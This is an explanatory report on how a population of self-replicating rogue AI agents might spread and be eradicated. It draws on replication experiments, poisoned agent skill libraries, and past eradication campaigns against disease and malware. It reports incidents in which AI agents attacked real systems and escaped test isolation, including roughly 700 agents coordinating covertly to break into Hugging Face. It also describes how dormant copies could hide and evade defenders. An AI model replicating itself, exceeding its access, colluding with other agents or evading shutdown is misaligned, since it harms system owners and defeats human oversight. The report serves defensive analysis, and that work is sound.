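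DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied malicious code more readily than any other model, but its infection collapsed once the planted skills were gone, because the skills it wrote were too specialised for agents to retrieve in later tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 wrote general-purpose skills that kept appearing in about 65% of tasks. A rogue AI population might similarly depend less on how easily its members copy themselves than on how often they encounter suitable new hosts.

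However, the formula wrongly predicted that the infection would sustain itself with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wu and colleagues think the infected skills crowded one another out, since agents retrieve only the five best matches for each task. The simple survival formula for AI copies also ignores competition between them, so it may be wrong for the same reason.

The infection's spread also depended on how quickly new skills replaced old ones. In a series of tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing a quarter of the library each round let the infection fall back to its initial rate. Replacing half made it grow and level off at about 53% of tasks. Replacing three quarters took it to 60% after five rounds, and it was still rising. The result for replacing half matches the tests in which the planted skills stayed in the library. When the planted skills were gone, the infection vanished at that same replacement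 rate, so its growth depended on a continuing source.

Searching for the planted skills' names found none of the 275 malicious skills that the agents had derived from them, because the agents had chosen new names. A campaign against a rogue AI population would similarly miss altered copies if it searched only for exact copies of known files.

Stopping reproduction worked much better. Adding four lines to the agents' instructions, telling them to distrust and not reproduce the suspicious patterns, cut the infection rate to at most 6.7% in every test. Wu and colleagues also describe a library in which agents cannot retrieve a new skill until a trusted reviewer signs it. They prove that this ends the spread even if nobody finds the infected skills, as long as the signatures cannot be forged. Both measures rely on the defenders owning the library and writing the agents' instructions. Defenders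 don't have that control over a rogue population, though they have some over its potential hosts.

### Do copies get better?

Zhou and Freeman also measured how much copies gain from earlier copies' notes. They had Qwen3.5-9B set up an AI model on unfamiliar hardware, then gave its notes on errors and failed strategies to a fresh instance of Qwen3.5-9B. The success rate rose from 45% in the first of six generations to between 61% and 84% in the later ones.

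This is the best direct evidence for the third premise, that a population improves with time. The gain was large and required only text files. But the agents practised a single kind of task, which stayed the same throughout. Nobody changed the hardware to make their old notes useless, as defenders could do by patching software. The rate also varied between generations, so the result doesn't support projecting a steady upward trend.

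By contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's results did not improve when the researchers let it query Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, because it could not formulate useful questions. A small model on a hijacked device might therefore gain less than expected from secret access to a leading commercial model.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built also used information published after its model was trained. It read public security notices and exploited three software flaws disclosed in 2026. A population running an old model can therefore exploit some new flaws as long as it can read the internet. Defenders read the same notices, and each flaw is useful only until they install the fix.

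The largest improvement in any of these experiments came from changing the model. Claude's rise from 6% to 81% in Palisade's test took nine months of work by Anthropic, and a rogue population could not have obtained the new weights without stealing them. The open-weight Qwen models, which anyone can download, also improved, from zero to 13% between two versions of the same size. So far, the evidence that populations can improve mostly shows that AI developers can improve their models. None of it compares the pace of improvement with that of defenders who have the same or better models.

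### Incidents outside the laboratory

AI agents have broken into real systems, but no known case involved self-replication. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner organisation, the test environment did have access, and the models attacked real systems as if these were part of the exercise. The models lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products. After reviewing this and similar incidents, Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

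OpenAI's agents went further in July 2026. Axios notes that they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, which Anthropic's models had no need to do. They broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. This shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend. But the group was large because OpenAI had started that many agents for an evaluation, not because the agents had copied themselves.

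None of these incidents counts as loss of control as the 2026 International AI Safety Report defines it, because developers could switch off the computers the models ran on. But the incidents show that instructions and test boundaries do not reliably keep capable agents out of other people's systems.

Malicious code for agents is also in circulation. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills in online marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones. People wrote and published these skills. They show that the route exists, but it is unknown whether agents are already reproducing them in private libraries.

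In 2024, METR set out a rogue replication threat model that treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Later experiments have shown that agents can now acquire resources by taking over poorly defended computers and using them to run further copies. The experiments provide less evidence for the rest of the model, because the agents did not have to keep a captured server for months while its owner, the police and security companies tried to take it back.

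The companies' safety rules have moved in the opposite direction from the experimental results. According to Palisade, Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that does not delay a model's release. These changes make it less certain that developers will report regularly on replication, but they do not make replication less likely.

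### The premises and the evidence

The table separates the parts of each premise, because some have much better support than others.

| Premise | Shown in tests | Seen outside tests | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies can make further copies | Open-weight models spread through several generations on weakly defended machines (Palisade; Guan and colleagues) | Agents broke into real systems, but without copying themselves | Copying faster than active defenders remove copies |
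| Growth has no useful bound | A worm reached 62% of a 33-machine network in a week; 15 television boxes ran one model | Criminals hijacked over two million cheap devices | A self-directing AI population on such devices, or one large enough to cause intolerable harm |
| A few survivors can restart the population | A four-server chain began with one copy; malicious skills outlived their source with three of six models (Wu and colleagues) | Nothing comparable for AI copies | Recovery of an AI population after a removal campaign |
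| The survivors regain the capacity for harm | No direct test | No known case | Recovery of lost access, money and tools while defenders respond |
| The population improves with time | Inherited notes raised success from 45% to as much as 84% on one task (Zhou and Freeman) | Developers keep releasing stronger open-weight models | Improvement that outpaces the defenders' |

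## What has it taken to eradicate other replicators?

Most past campaigns to eradicate a disease, pest or piece of malware have failed. The successes relied on features of the target that a rogue AI population may lack.

### Smallpox

In 1953, several countries rejected a proposal to eradicate smallpox because they thought it was infeasible. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal six years later but gave it little money. Smallpox disappeared from some 30 countries over the next seven years, but it kept spreading in South Asia, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa. An intensive campaign began in 1967 with an international budget of $2.4 million a year, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, put the total cost at $298 million. The countries that still had the disease paid about two-thirds of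 that.

The original plan to eradicate smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population. In late 1966, however, the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine during an outbreak in eastern Nigeria. His team looked for each patient and vaccinated only the people nearby, and the outbreak stopped. Other teams adopted the method and ended outbreaks even where many people were unvaccinated.

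Miller and colleagues explain why smallpox suited this approach. Everyone who fell ill developed a rash that a health worker could recognise without a laboratory test. The disease spread slowly enough for a team to reach a patient's contacts in time. A single dose of vaccine worked at once, lasted at least five to ten years and did not spoil in the heat. Smallpox also had no animal host from which it could return.

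The Rockefeller Foundation began a campaign against yellow fever in 1915, but it failed because the virus also lived in wild animals. The disease seemed to have stopped spreading in the Americas by 1928. Then new cases appeared, and by 1932 it was clear that there was an animal host. The leaders of the later smallpox campaign considered smallpox unique and could not name another disease they expected anyone to eradicate.

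The eradication campaign ended the spread of smallpox, but laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold known stocks of the virus under guard. In 1978, a laboratory strain killed a woman in Birmingham, England. Miller and colleagues point out that nobody could prove a virus extinct without checking every place where someone might have stored it, and that scientists can now build some viruses from published genomes. Defenders against a rogue AI population would probably not know where its dormant copies were.

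### Polio

The campaign against polio began in 1988 and achieved most of its reduction in the first 15 years. Miller and colleagues report that cases fell from about 1,000 a day in 1988 to fewer than four a day in 2003, and that the number of countries with endemic polio fell from 125 to six. More than two decades later, wild polio still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Annual wild polio cases have risen and fallen near zero without reaching it. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 6 cases in 2021, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. The campaign aimed to stop the spread of wild polio during 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 11 August 2026 there had been 18 wild cases, three fewer than at the same point in 2025.

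The trend then reversed. By 23 October, Afghanistan had 42 cases, twice its total for all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Afghan health authorities attribute the rise to the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan confirmed its 11th case of the year around the start of December (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). The two countries have therefore had at least 53 cases in 2026, already more than in 2025.

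Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so 53 cases imply more than 10,000 infections. In 2025, WHO recorded 760 detections of wild virus in sewage, healthy children and other sources, compared with 52 people with paralysis. In Sudan, health workers found polio in 2004, more than three years after the last reported case. Miller and colleagues note that surveillance there had seemed entirely satisfactory, but laboratory studies showed that one type of the virus had circulated undetected for over three years and another for nearly five.

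The oral polio vaccine, which made most of this progress possible, also causes outbreaks. It contains a live, weakened virus that multiplies in the child who swallows it and can pass to other people. This helps to protect people whom vaccinators never reach, but as the virus spreads it can mutate and regain the ability to paralyse. In a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Understanding the Economics of Microbial Threats* (2018), the polio modeller Kimberly Thompson argued that the live vaccine can therefore control polio but not eradicate it. An injected vaccine made from killed virus does not carry this risk, but it costs more, needs trained staff and does not spread from child to child.

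Vaccine-derived poliovirus now paralyses more people than wild poliovirus. A *polio fact sheet* (2025) gives 463 vaccine-derived cases worldwide in 2024, almost five times the number of wild cases. In one week of July 2026, WHO listed new detections in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Laos and South Sudan, none of which has endemic wild polio. Some people with immune disorders shed vaccine virus for months or years without feeling ill, and no known treatment stops the shedding.

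Stopping the live vaccine is also risky. In a 2004 WHO model, the chance of an outbreak within two years of stopping it worldwide was over 60%. After countries withdrew one of its three components in 2016, the corresponding vaccine-derived virus caused outbreaks in dozens of countries. Like the live vaccine, a defensive AI that copied itself between computers to hunt rogue copies could reach neglected places but could also become a new threat.

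A setback in one region can also undo eradication in others. In 2003 and 2004, local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano refused a polio vaccine they believed was contaminated. Polio spread to at least nine countries that had been free of it, and the campaign had to vaccinate again across an area with more than 300 million people.

International spending on polio eradication passed $3 billion by 2004 and has since reached roughly $20 billion. Much of this money pays for repeating work that has already succeeded. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases in the early 1990s and 31 in 2025 (Xinhua, *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*, 2026), but it still plans to vaccinate more than 45 million children in one week of December 2026 (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026*, 2026). *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) reported in February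 that funding gaps were putting the campaign at risk.

### Rats on South Georgia and mice on Gough Island

Pests rarely cross to or from an island without help, so a campaign there can remove every pest without the rest of the world's cooperation. Because the result is local, it counts as elimination rather than eradication.

Sealing and whaling ships brought rats to South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic, where the rats ate the eggs and chicks of seabirds. Between 2011 and 2015, the South Georgia Heritage Trust, a charity, dropped poisoned bait from helicopters over about 1,000 square kilometres of the island. The project cost roughly £10 million. Rats do not cross the island's large glaciers, so the team could clear one area at a time without rats moving back in from the next area. More than two years after the last drop, searchers returned with sniffer dogs and thousands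 of detection devices. They found no rats, and the trust declared the island free of rodents in 2018.

Gough Island, in the same ocean, covers only about 65 square kilometres. Its house mice eat seabird chicks alive. In 2021, the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and its partners spread poisoned bait over the whole island by helicopter, for about £9 million. That December, a few months after the last drop, a camera recorded a live mouse, and the survivors later repopulated the island.

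The two teams used much the same method, but the one with far less ground to cover failed, and nobody is certain why. Slugs may have eaten some of the bait, or some mice may have preferred other food. A mouse also ranges over a much smaller area than a rat, so a narrow gap in the bait can leave it without any. On other islands, too, mouse campaigns have failed more often than rat campaigns.

The arithmetic is harsh even without such gaps. If a pest population has N members and each has the same small, independent chance s of surviving the poison, the chance that all of them die is about

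exp(−Ns)

Suppose an island has 500,000 mice. A poison that misses one in 100,000 leaves five alive on average and has only a 0.7% chance of killing them all. If it misses one in a million, the chance is 61%. For a 95% chance, it can miss only about one in ten million.

The 133,000 AI copies that could run on two million hijacked television boxes would also be hard to eradicate. For a 95% chance of removing them all in one operation, each copy's chance of surviving would have to be below about one in 2.6 million. Repeating the operation would help only with copies that the method could reach.

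The pause before the final survey on South Georgia was meant to make any surviving rats easier to find. A few survivors would be almost impossible to find immediately, but after two breeding seasons they would have had many descendants. Waiting would not make a dormant AI copy easier to find, because it would not be multiplying.

### The screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, mostly livestock. The United States fought it by breeding huge numbers of male flies, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them. Wild females mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. The fly was eliminated from the United States in 1966, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026).

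This method gets stronger as the target gets rarer. If N is the number of wild males, S the number of sterile males released in each generation and R the growth per generation without them, the next generation has

RN × N/(N + S)

wild males. Suppose there are a million wild males, the population would grow fivefold per generation and the government releases nine million sterile males each time. Only one mating in ten is fertile, so the next generation has 500,000 wild males. The same release then cuts their number to about 132,000, then to 9,500, then to 50, and then to none.

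The method works only if the ratio of sterile to wild males exceeds R − 1, which is four to one in this example. If the government could release only three million sterile males, the wild males would increase to 1.25 million, and the sterile share would shrink with each generation.

After 1966, screwworm flies kept coming back from Mexico. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* reports 473 cases in the United States in 1971 and nearly 100,000 in 1972. The United States and its neighbours then pushed the fly south, country by country, to the Darien Gap, a stretch of rainforest between Panama and Colombia. Regular releases of sterile flies held it there for about two decades and cost roughly $15 million a year. The releases had to continue indefinitely because the fly survived throughout South America.

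In 2023, the fly broke through and spread across Central America and Mexico, where Gibbs reports more than 209,400 animal cases by October 2026. It reached the United States in June 2026. The American campaign had released 500 million sterile flies a week in the 1960s and 1970s, but governments closed most of the factories once the danger seemed over. Before the fly reached the United States, only one factory remained in the hemisphere, and it produced 100 million flies a week. The entomologist Dave Taylor, who had spent much of his career on the problem, blamed overconfidence.

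New World screwworm cases in the United States fell from 30 in June to 14 in July and four in August, and the agriculture secretary cited these figures as evidence that the response was working. But by mid-November there had been 139 cases in three states, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026), and officials were restricting the movement of animals in all or parts of 31 Texas counties. Charles (2026), in *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*, reports more than 100 cases in November alone, over half of the total. Davies (2026), in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest as shortage of sterile flies complicates*, describes a shortage of sterile flies as the screwworm spreads. A Texas factory that can supply 300 million sterile flies a week is due to open in April 2027.

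Defenders against rogue AI have no equivalent of the sterile fly, which becomes more effective as its target population shrinks. The nearest substitute might be decoys, such as fake vulnerable computers that report any program that breaks in. If a tenth of the targets a copy can find are decoys, each attack has a one in ten chance of exposing it, whether there are a million copies or three. Decoys would therefore remain equally effective as copies became rarer, unlike a search for individual copies, which would become less effective. They would not expose a copy that stopped attacking.

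### Conficker and Emotet

The Conficker worm began to spread among Windows computers in November 2008. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but millions of owners had not installed the fix. Each day, computers infected with the early versions calculated 250 web addresses from the date and checked them for instructions. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group organised registries around the world to block those too.

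The group largely succeeded in cutting the worm's authors off from the computers they had infected, but cleaning those computers was harder. Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found in 2015 that nearly a million were still infected, six years after the group took over the addresses and long after the authors had given up. National centres that help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm without a controller was not worth removing.

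Defenders could see the internet addresses of the infected machines, because the worm kept contacting computers that the group controlled. But to remove the worm, somebody also had to persuade each owner to act, or have the legal power to act without the owner. If the peak was eight million machines, which is within the range of estimates, the number of infected machines halved about every two years. At that rate, the last million infections would take another 40 years to disappear.

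Police were able to delete copies of Emotet remotely. Emotet was malware that spread mostly by email, and the criminals who ran it sold other gangs access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its control servers and used them to send infected machines a file that uninstalled the malware on 25 April. A new version appeared in November. Another criminal network, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot had already infected, and Emotet was soon sending out waves of email again.

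Conficker persisted because individual machines stayed infected. Police deleted most of Emotet's running copies, but it could still come back because people who had the code were free and another network was available to distribute it. Anyone who kept a copy of a rogue AI's files could likewise restart the population, even if no running copy survived.

### Has anyone eradicated a computer worm?

The best candidate for an eradicated computer worm is the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in November 1988. It infected perhaps 6,000 computers, around a tenth of the internet at the time. Their administrators were experts who could exchange fixes directly, and they cleared the worm within days. It did not install itself permanently, so restarting a repaired machine removed it. Its source code still exists, but almost all the systems it attacked are gone.

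There is no clear case of anyone deliberately removing every copy of a worm that had been widespread for years. A campaign against a version of the spying program PlugX that copies itself onto USB drives shows one reason. In 2023, the security company Sekoia took control of an abandoned server that tens of thousands of infected computers still contacted each day. French police and later the FBI used the server to make computers delete the program, and the FBI cleaned about 4,200 in the United States. But they could not reach USB drives that were not plugged in or computers that were never online.

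Old worms mostly fade because their hosts disappear, as people replace their computers and new operating systems lack the flaws that the worms exploit. Their authors also stop releasing new versions. Even so, the decline is slow. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker infections declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP, an old operating system where the worm had thrived.

A rogue AI population might not fade in this way. AI agents adapted to unfamiliar hardware in Zhou and Freeman's tests and exploited newly disclosed flaws in Guan and colleagues' experiment. A population with both abilities could adapt as its host machines changed. Waiting for obsolescence, which could work against a fixed program, might therefore help such a population.

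### What predicts success, and how AI compares

Five properties account for much of the difference between these campaigns: whether defenders can detect the target, whether it has a refuge, whether they have a tool that works on every individual, how quickly the target reproduces, and whether funding lasts. The table scores six targets and a rogue AI population on each property. The scores are judgments, and six campaigns chosen for contrast can't show how much each property matters.

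| | Smallpox | Polio | South Georgia rats | Gough mice | Screwworm | Conficker | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| No refuge | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Tool works on every individual | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, with enough flies | No | No |
| Slow reproduction | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Probably not |
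| Funding lasts | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Unknown |
| Outcome | Eradicated | Near zero since about 2003 | Eliminated | Failed | Eliminated, then returned | Contained | – |

Running AI copies are moderately detectable because they have to use electricity and processors, and most also need to send traffic or spend money. A cloud company can see much of this, while the owner of a television box probably sees nothing. Copies that do no obvious harm would resemble silent polio infections, and defenders who counted only reported crimes would miss them. Miller and colleagues note that surveillance has to become more sensitive as a target gets rarer, which produces more false alarms. Smallpox laboratories tested thousands of skin samples from people who did not have smallpox, and AI defenders would similarly have to investigate many legitimate agents.

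Smallpox had no refuge, and this is probably the condition for eradication that a rogue AI population is furthest from meeting. Copies can lie dormant on disconnected disks or run in countries that refuse to help. A stolen model would have few places to run only if it needed a data centre.

Defenders have no tool that works on every copy. The closest is that a company can cut off every instruction replicator that uses its model, but this only works until the replicators switch to another model. Copies of the same model might also share a weakness, such as a text that makes them all stop working, but nobody has demonstrated one against a rogue population. Any copies that survived such an attack would multiply, as drug-resistant bacteria do.

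AI copies could also reproduce much faster than smallpox, which took about two weeks to pass from one person to the next. In Palisade's chain of four servers, each step took under an hour. Network logs and payment records could still show which machines each copy contacted, but software would have to do the tracing, and the companies holding the records would have to release them almost immediately. Slower replicators on household devices would give investigators days.

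Vaccinators had to travel to each village, but a software company can send an update to millions of devices in a day, and a cloud company can close every account that matches a pattern. A campaign against a rogue AI could therefore remove the first 99% of copies much faster than any campaign against a disease. These methods would help less with devices that no longer receive updates.

Funding is the hardest property to predict. Governments closed the screwworm factories once the factories had succeeded, and some internet providers lost interest in Conficker once it seemed harmless. Funders of an AI campaign would also be tempted to stop whenever visible harm fell, even if the remaining copies could grow back within months. Every country would have to keep paying. A campaign against the mosquito that carries yellow fever had largely cleared it from the Americas by 1961, except in the United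 States, where the programme received little support. By the 1980s, the mosquito was back across Central and South America.

These scores describe an established population. Defenders have done better against replicators they attacked early. The SARS virus infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003. Health services stopped it within about eight months, without a vaccine, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. This worked partly because people with SARS were most infectious after they became visibly ill. A rogue AI population might leave defenders much less time. If it doubled every 1.6 days, as the worm in Guan and colleagues' test network did, 50 copies would become 100,000 in less than 18 days.

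## What would an all-out campaign involve, and what would it cost?

Closing accounts and cleaning a few servers might be enough against fifty copies, but defenders facing 100,000 would have to act on the networks, data centres and power supplies that the copies share with everyone else.

Gruetzemacher divides the response to such an incident into two steps. Defenders first cut the AI off from the infrastructure it needs to run and spread. They then remove it, which he calls threat neutralization, and lift the restrictions only afterward.

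### Cutting the population off

An AI that operates on a global scale depends on data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher lists these roughly in order of how much harm shutting each one down would do. Today's replicators need only some of them. A copy on a hijacked television box needs electricity and a network connection, but not robots or factories unless it has to maintain its own hardware.

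Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes according to how drastic a response they justify.

| Class | What defenders do | Harm from the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely and isolate particular systems, up to a single data centre | Local disruption |
| 1 | Close groups of data centres, split or disrupt networks, disable robots | Severe economic damage and possible failure of supply chains |
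| 2 | Shut down critical infrastructure, including power and production | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

As a rule of thumb, he suggests moving up a class when the incident has done about as much damage as the stronger measures would cause. That may be too late if the population is growing. If damage were proportional to the number of copies and doubled every five days, it would rise from 1% of the threshold to the threshold in about 33 days, and defenders would then face a hundred times as many copies.

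Recent experiments point towards populations that resemble one of Gruetzemacher's categories, the "ARA swarm". This is a large number of replicating agents spread across cloud servers and household devices. Each agent is only modestly or moderately capable, but the swarm is hard to eradicate because it is widespread, copies itself and adapts to avoid detection.

None of the three classes suits a swarm well. A swarm is too widespread for Class 0 measures, and a population of AIs committing small-scale fraud would not justify turning off the power. Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI that has spread to consumer devices may not depend on such infrastructure.

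### Why lifting the restrictions early undoes the work

If defenders lift the restrictions before removing the AI, Gruetzemacher expects the threat to return at almost its old strength. Suppose a two-week shutdown stops a million copies from spreading, and a tenth of them disappear during it. If the population doubles every five days once the networks return, it makes up the loss in about 18 hours. The shutdown would take everyone else offline for two weeks and delay the AI by only slightly longer.

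Those two weeks help only if defenders use them to remove copies or fix weaknesses. A network shutdown makes both harder because defenders' fastest tools, such as automatic software updates and remote account closures, work over the internet.

A dormant copy could also wait for the restrictions to end. In Gruetzemacher's example, an AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing their efforts, the program restarts the AI, which has now learned from its first failure. A month under restrictions with no sign of the AI would therefore be weak evidence that the campaign had worked, as would a search that found no copies but couldn't reach every hiding place.

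According to Gruetzemacher, the surest remedy is to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the infrastructure. Governments might restore electricity, for example, but leave networks and household devices disconnected. Replacing networks and computers would give people nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts anyone would go that far unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. Even then, people could bring back a dormant copy by loading old backups onto the new machines.

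### Three options with global reach

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, of the American research organisation RAND, examines the most drastic measures in more detail. He chose three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. He left out more limited measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres.

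The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces a burst of energy that causes sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. The pulse reaches a wide area but is strong in only a small part of it. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings weaken the pulse and some devices resist it better than others. The large data centres that defenders would most want to disable might be among the best shielded.

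Even if every machine in that tenth failed, copies elsewhere would survive. Many dormant copies within it might also survive, because long cables pick up far more of the pulse than short ones, and a disk stored in a drawer has no cables attached.

The electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would probably damage power grids more reliably than computers. People would lose the electricity, communications and computing they needed to fight the remaining copies. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back. Vermeer concludes that using the pulse may not be viable.

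Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it may not be possible. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The companies that run the internet's backbone could stop directing traffic. Nearly all of them would have to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- The operators of the domain name system's root servers could switch them off. This system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this option more practical. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired.
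- Engineers could disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, and traffic could still travel over satellites and private links.

The domain name system exists because people find names easier to use than numbers. A capable AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses, so switching off the root servers might hinder people more than it hindered the AI. Vermeer judges that all three methods would at best slow or stop the AI's spread. Defenders would still need another way to eradicate it, and would have to coordinate that effort without the internet.

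The effect would also depend on the kind of replicator. An instruction replicator would stop working when it lost its connection to the company's model, while a weight replicator could keep running and spread within any office or home network that still worked.

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue copies need. A hunter/killer AI would search for the copies and delete them. In the growth model, vermin would lower the ceiling K, and hunters would raise the loss rate. A smaller rogue population would survive under the lower ceiling unless the vermin took every machine the two competed for.

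Both tools would have to spread through other people's computers, and the vermin would slow those computers down. A hunter would have an important advantage over the rogue copies because it could use whole data centres, while they would have to steal their computing power. But it might need so much independence to compete with a rogue AI that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them "highly speculative".

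He suggests combining the options, for instance by releasing AI tools first, then restricting the internet to limit spread, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher argues that AI tools act too slowly for the emergency cut-off and belong later, in the removal step.

Each order has a drawback. If the hunters go first, the population keeps spreading while they work. If the shutdown comes first, the hunters cannot travel either, unless defenders can keep some links open for them and block the rogue copies from using those links.

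### The price of an outage

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher describe the collateral damage but don't estimate its cost. Estimates for other kinds of outage give a sense of scale. In *Business Blackout* (2015), the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge modelled a cyberattack that cut off electricity to 93 million people in the northeastern United States. In the scenario, some areas regained power within a day, while others waited for weeks. The attack cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

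Eradication was worth at most $60 billion in the earlier example of a threat that stayed the same, so a blackout on this scale would make sense only against a much more dangerous population. If the blackout had a one in ten chance of removing the population, removal would have to prevent more than $2.4 trillion in harm.

An internet shutdown would probably cost less per day. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a highly connected country loses about $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people when its internet is down. At that rate, a month offline would cost the United States roughly $24 billion.

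The real cost would almost certainly be higher, because the estimate is ten years old and covers temporary interruptions, during which people can postpone purchases and companies can use up their stocks. Gruetzemacher warns that a disruption lasting only days could cause severe shortages or even a collapse of supply chains. Vermeer points out that financial systems, traffic control, emergency services and the control systems of power plants and factories also depend on the internet.

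### One refuge can defeat the campaign

Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* calls eradication a "weakest link" problem because it has to succeed everywhere. If 190 countries each had an independent 99% chance of removing every copy, the chance that all succeeded would be only 15%. Each country would need a 99.97% chance to raise the overall chance to 95%.

How much protection a refuge gives depends on how the copies look for new hosts. Barrett notes that if infections mixed evenly across the world, only the global level of immunity would matter. An AI worm with an R₀ of 5 dies out when more than 80% of the machines it tries are protected. Suppose one country has 2% of the world's machines and protects none of them, while the others protect 85% of theirs. If the worm attacked machines at random, about 83% of those it tried would be protected, and it would die out. If it mostly attacked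 machines inside the unprotected country, it would spread freely there. AI agents can choose their targets, so they would probably find such a place and stay there.

Copies would also leave the refuge. Suppose one a day reached the outside world, where copies were still being made 10% faster than they were lost. Each arrival would have a 9% chance of founding a lasting lineage, so a new lasting lineage would start about every 11 days. The other countries could never relax their defences.

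A country might have good reasons of its own not to finish an eradication campaign. Barrett's model combines the spread of a disease with each government's costs and benefits. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, few infections arrive from abroad, so the last country has less to gain from eliminating it at home. In some cases an agreement is enough, because each country prefers to eliminate the disease as long as the others do. In other cases the last country would still rather tolerate the disease, even though the world would gain from eradicating it.

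Suppose removing the last AI copies would cost one country $3 billion. It would gain $1 billion, and the rest of the world would gain $59 billion. The world as a whole would be $57 billion better off, but the country would lose $2 billion, so it would act only if the others paid or compelled it. But a government that knows it has the last copies can demand far more than $2 billion, and several governments might delay in the hope of being last.

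Barrett concludes that some eradication programmes need international institutions strong enough to enforce an agreement, and such institutions are rare. Even the smallpox campaign nearly failed for lack of support. WHO's members approved the campaign's first budget by only two votes, and cash donations totalled less than $200,000 a year over its first seven years. Some governments might also actively resist an AI campaign, because they wanted to study the rogue copies or suspected that foreign investigators asking to search their networks were spies.

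### When nobody knows who is attacking

International cooperation becomes harder still if governments suspect one another of causing the incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

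The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, they found out that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue AI agents were responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks as quickly as possible. A government can hardly mobilise against another country while asking for its close cooperation, so one that wrongly blamed China in the first days could lose the help it most needed.

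Waiting for certainty is also dangerous. In the week the players spent without an answer, a population that doubled every five days would grow to 2.6 times its original size, and one that doubled every 1.6 days would grow to about 21 times.

The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

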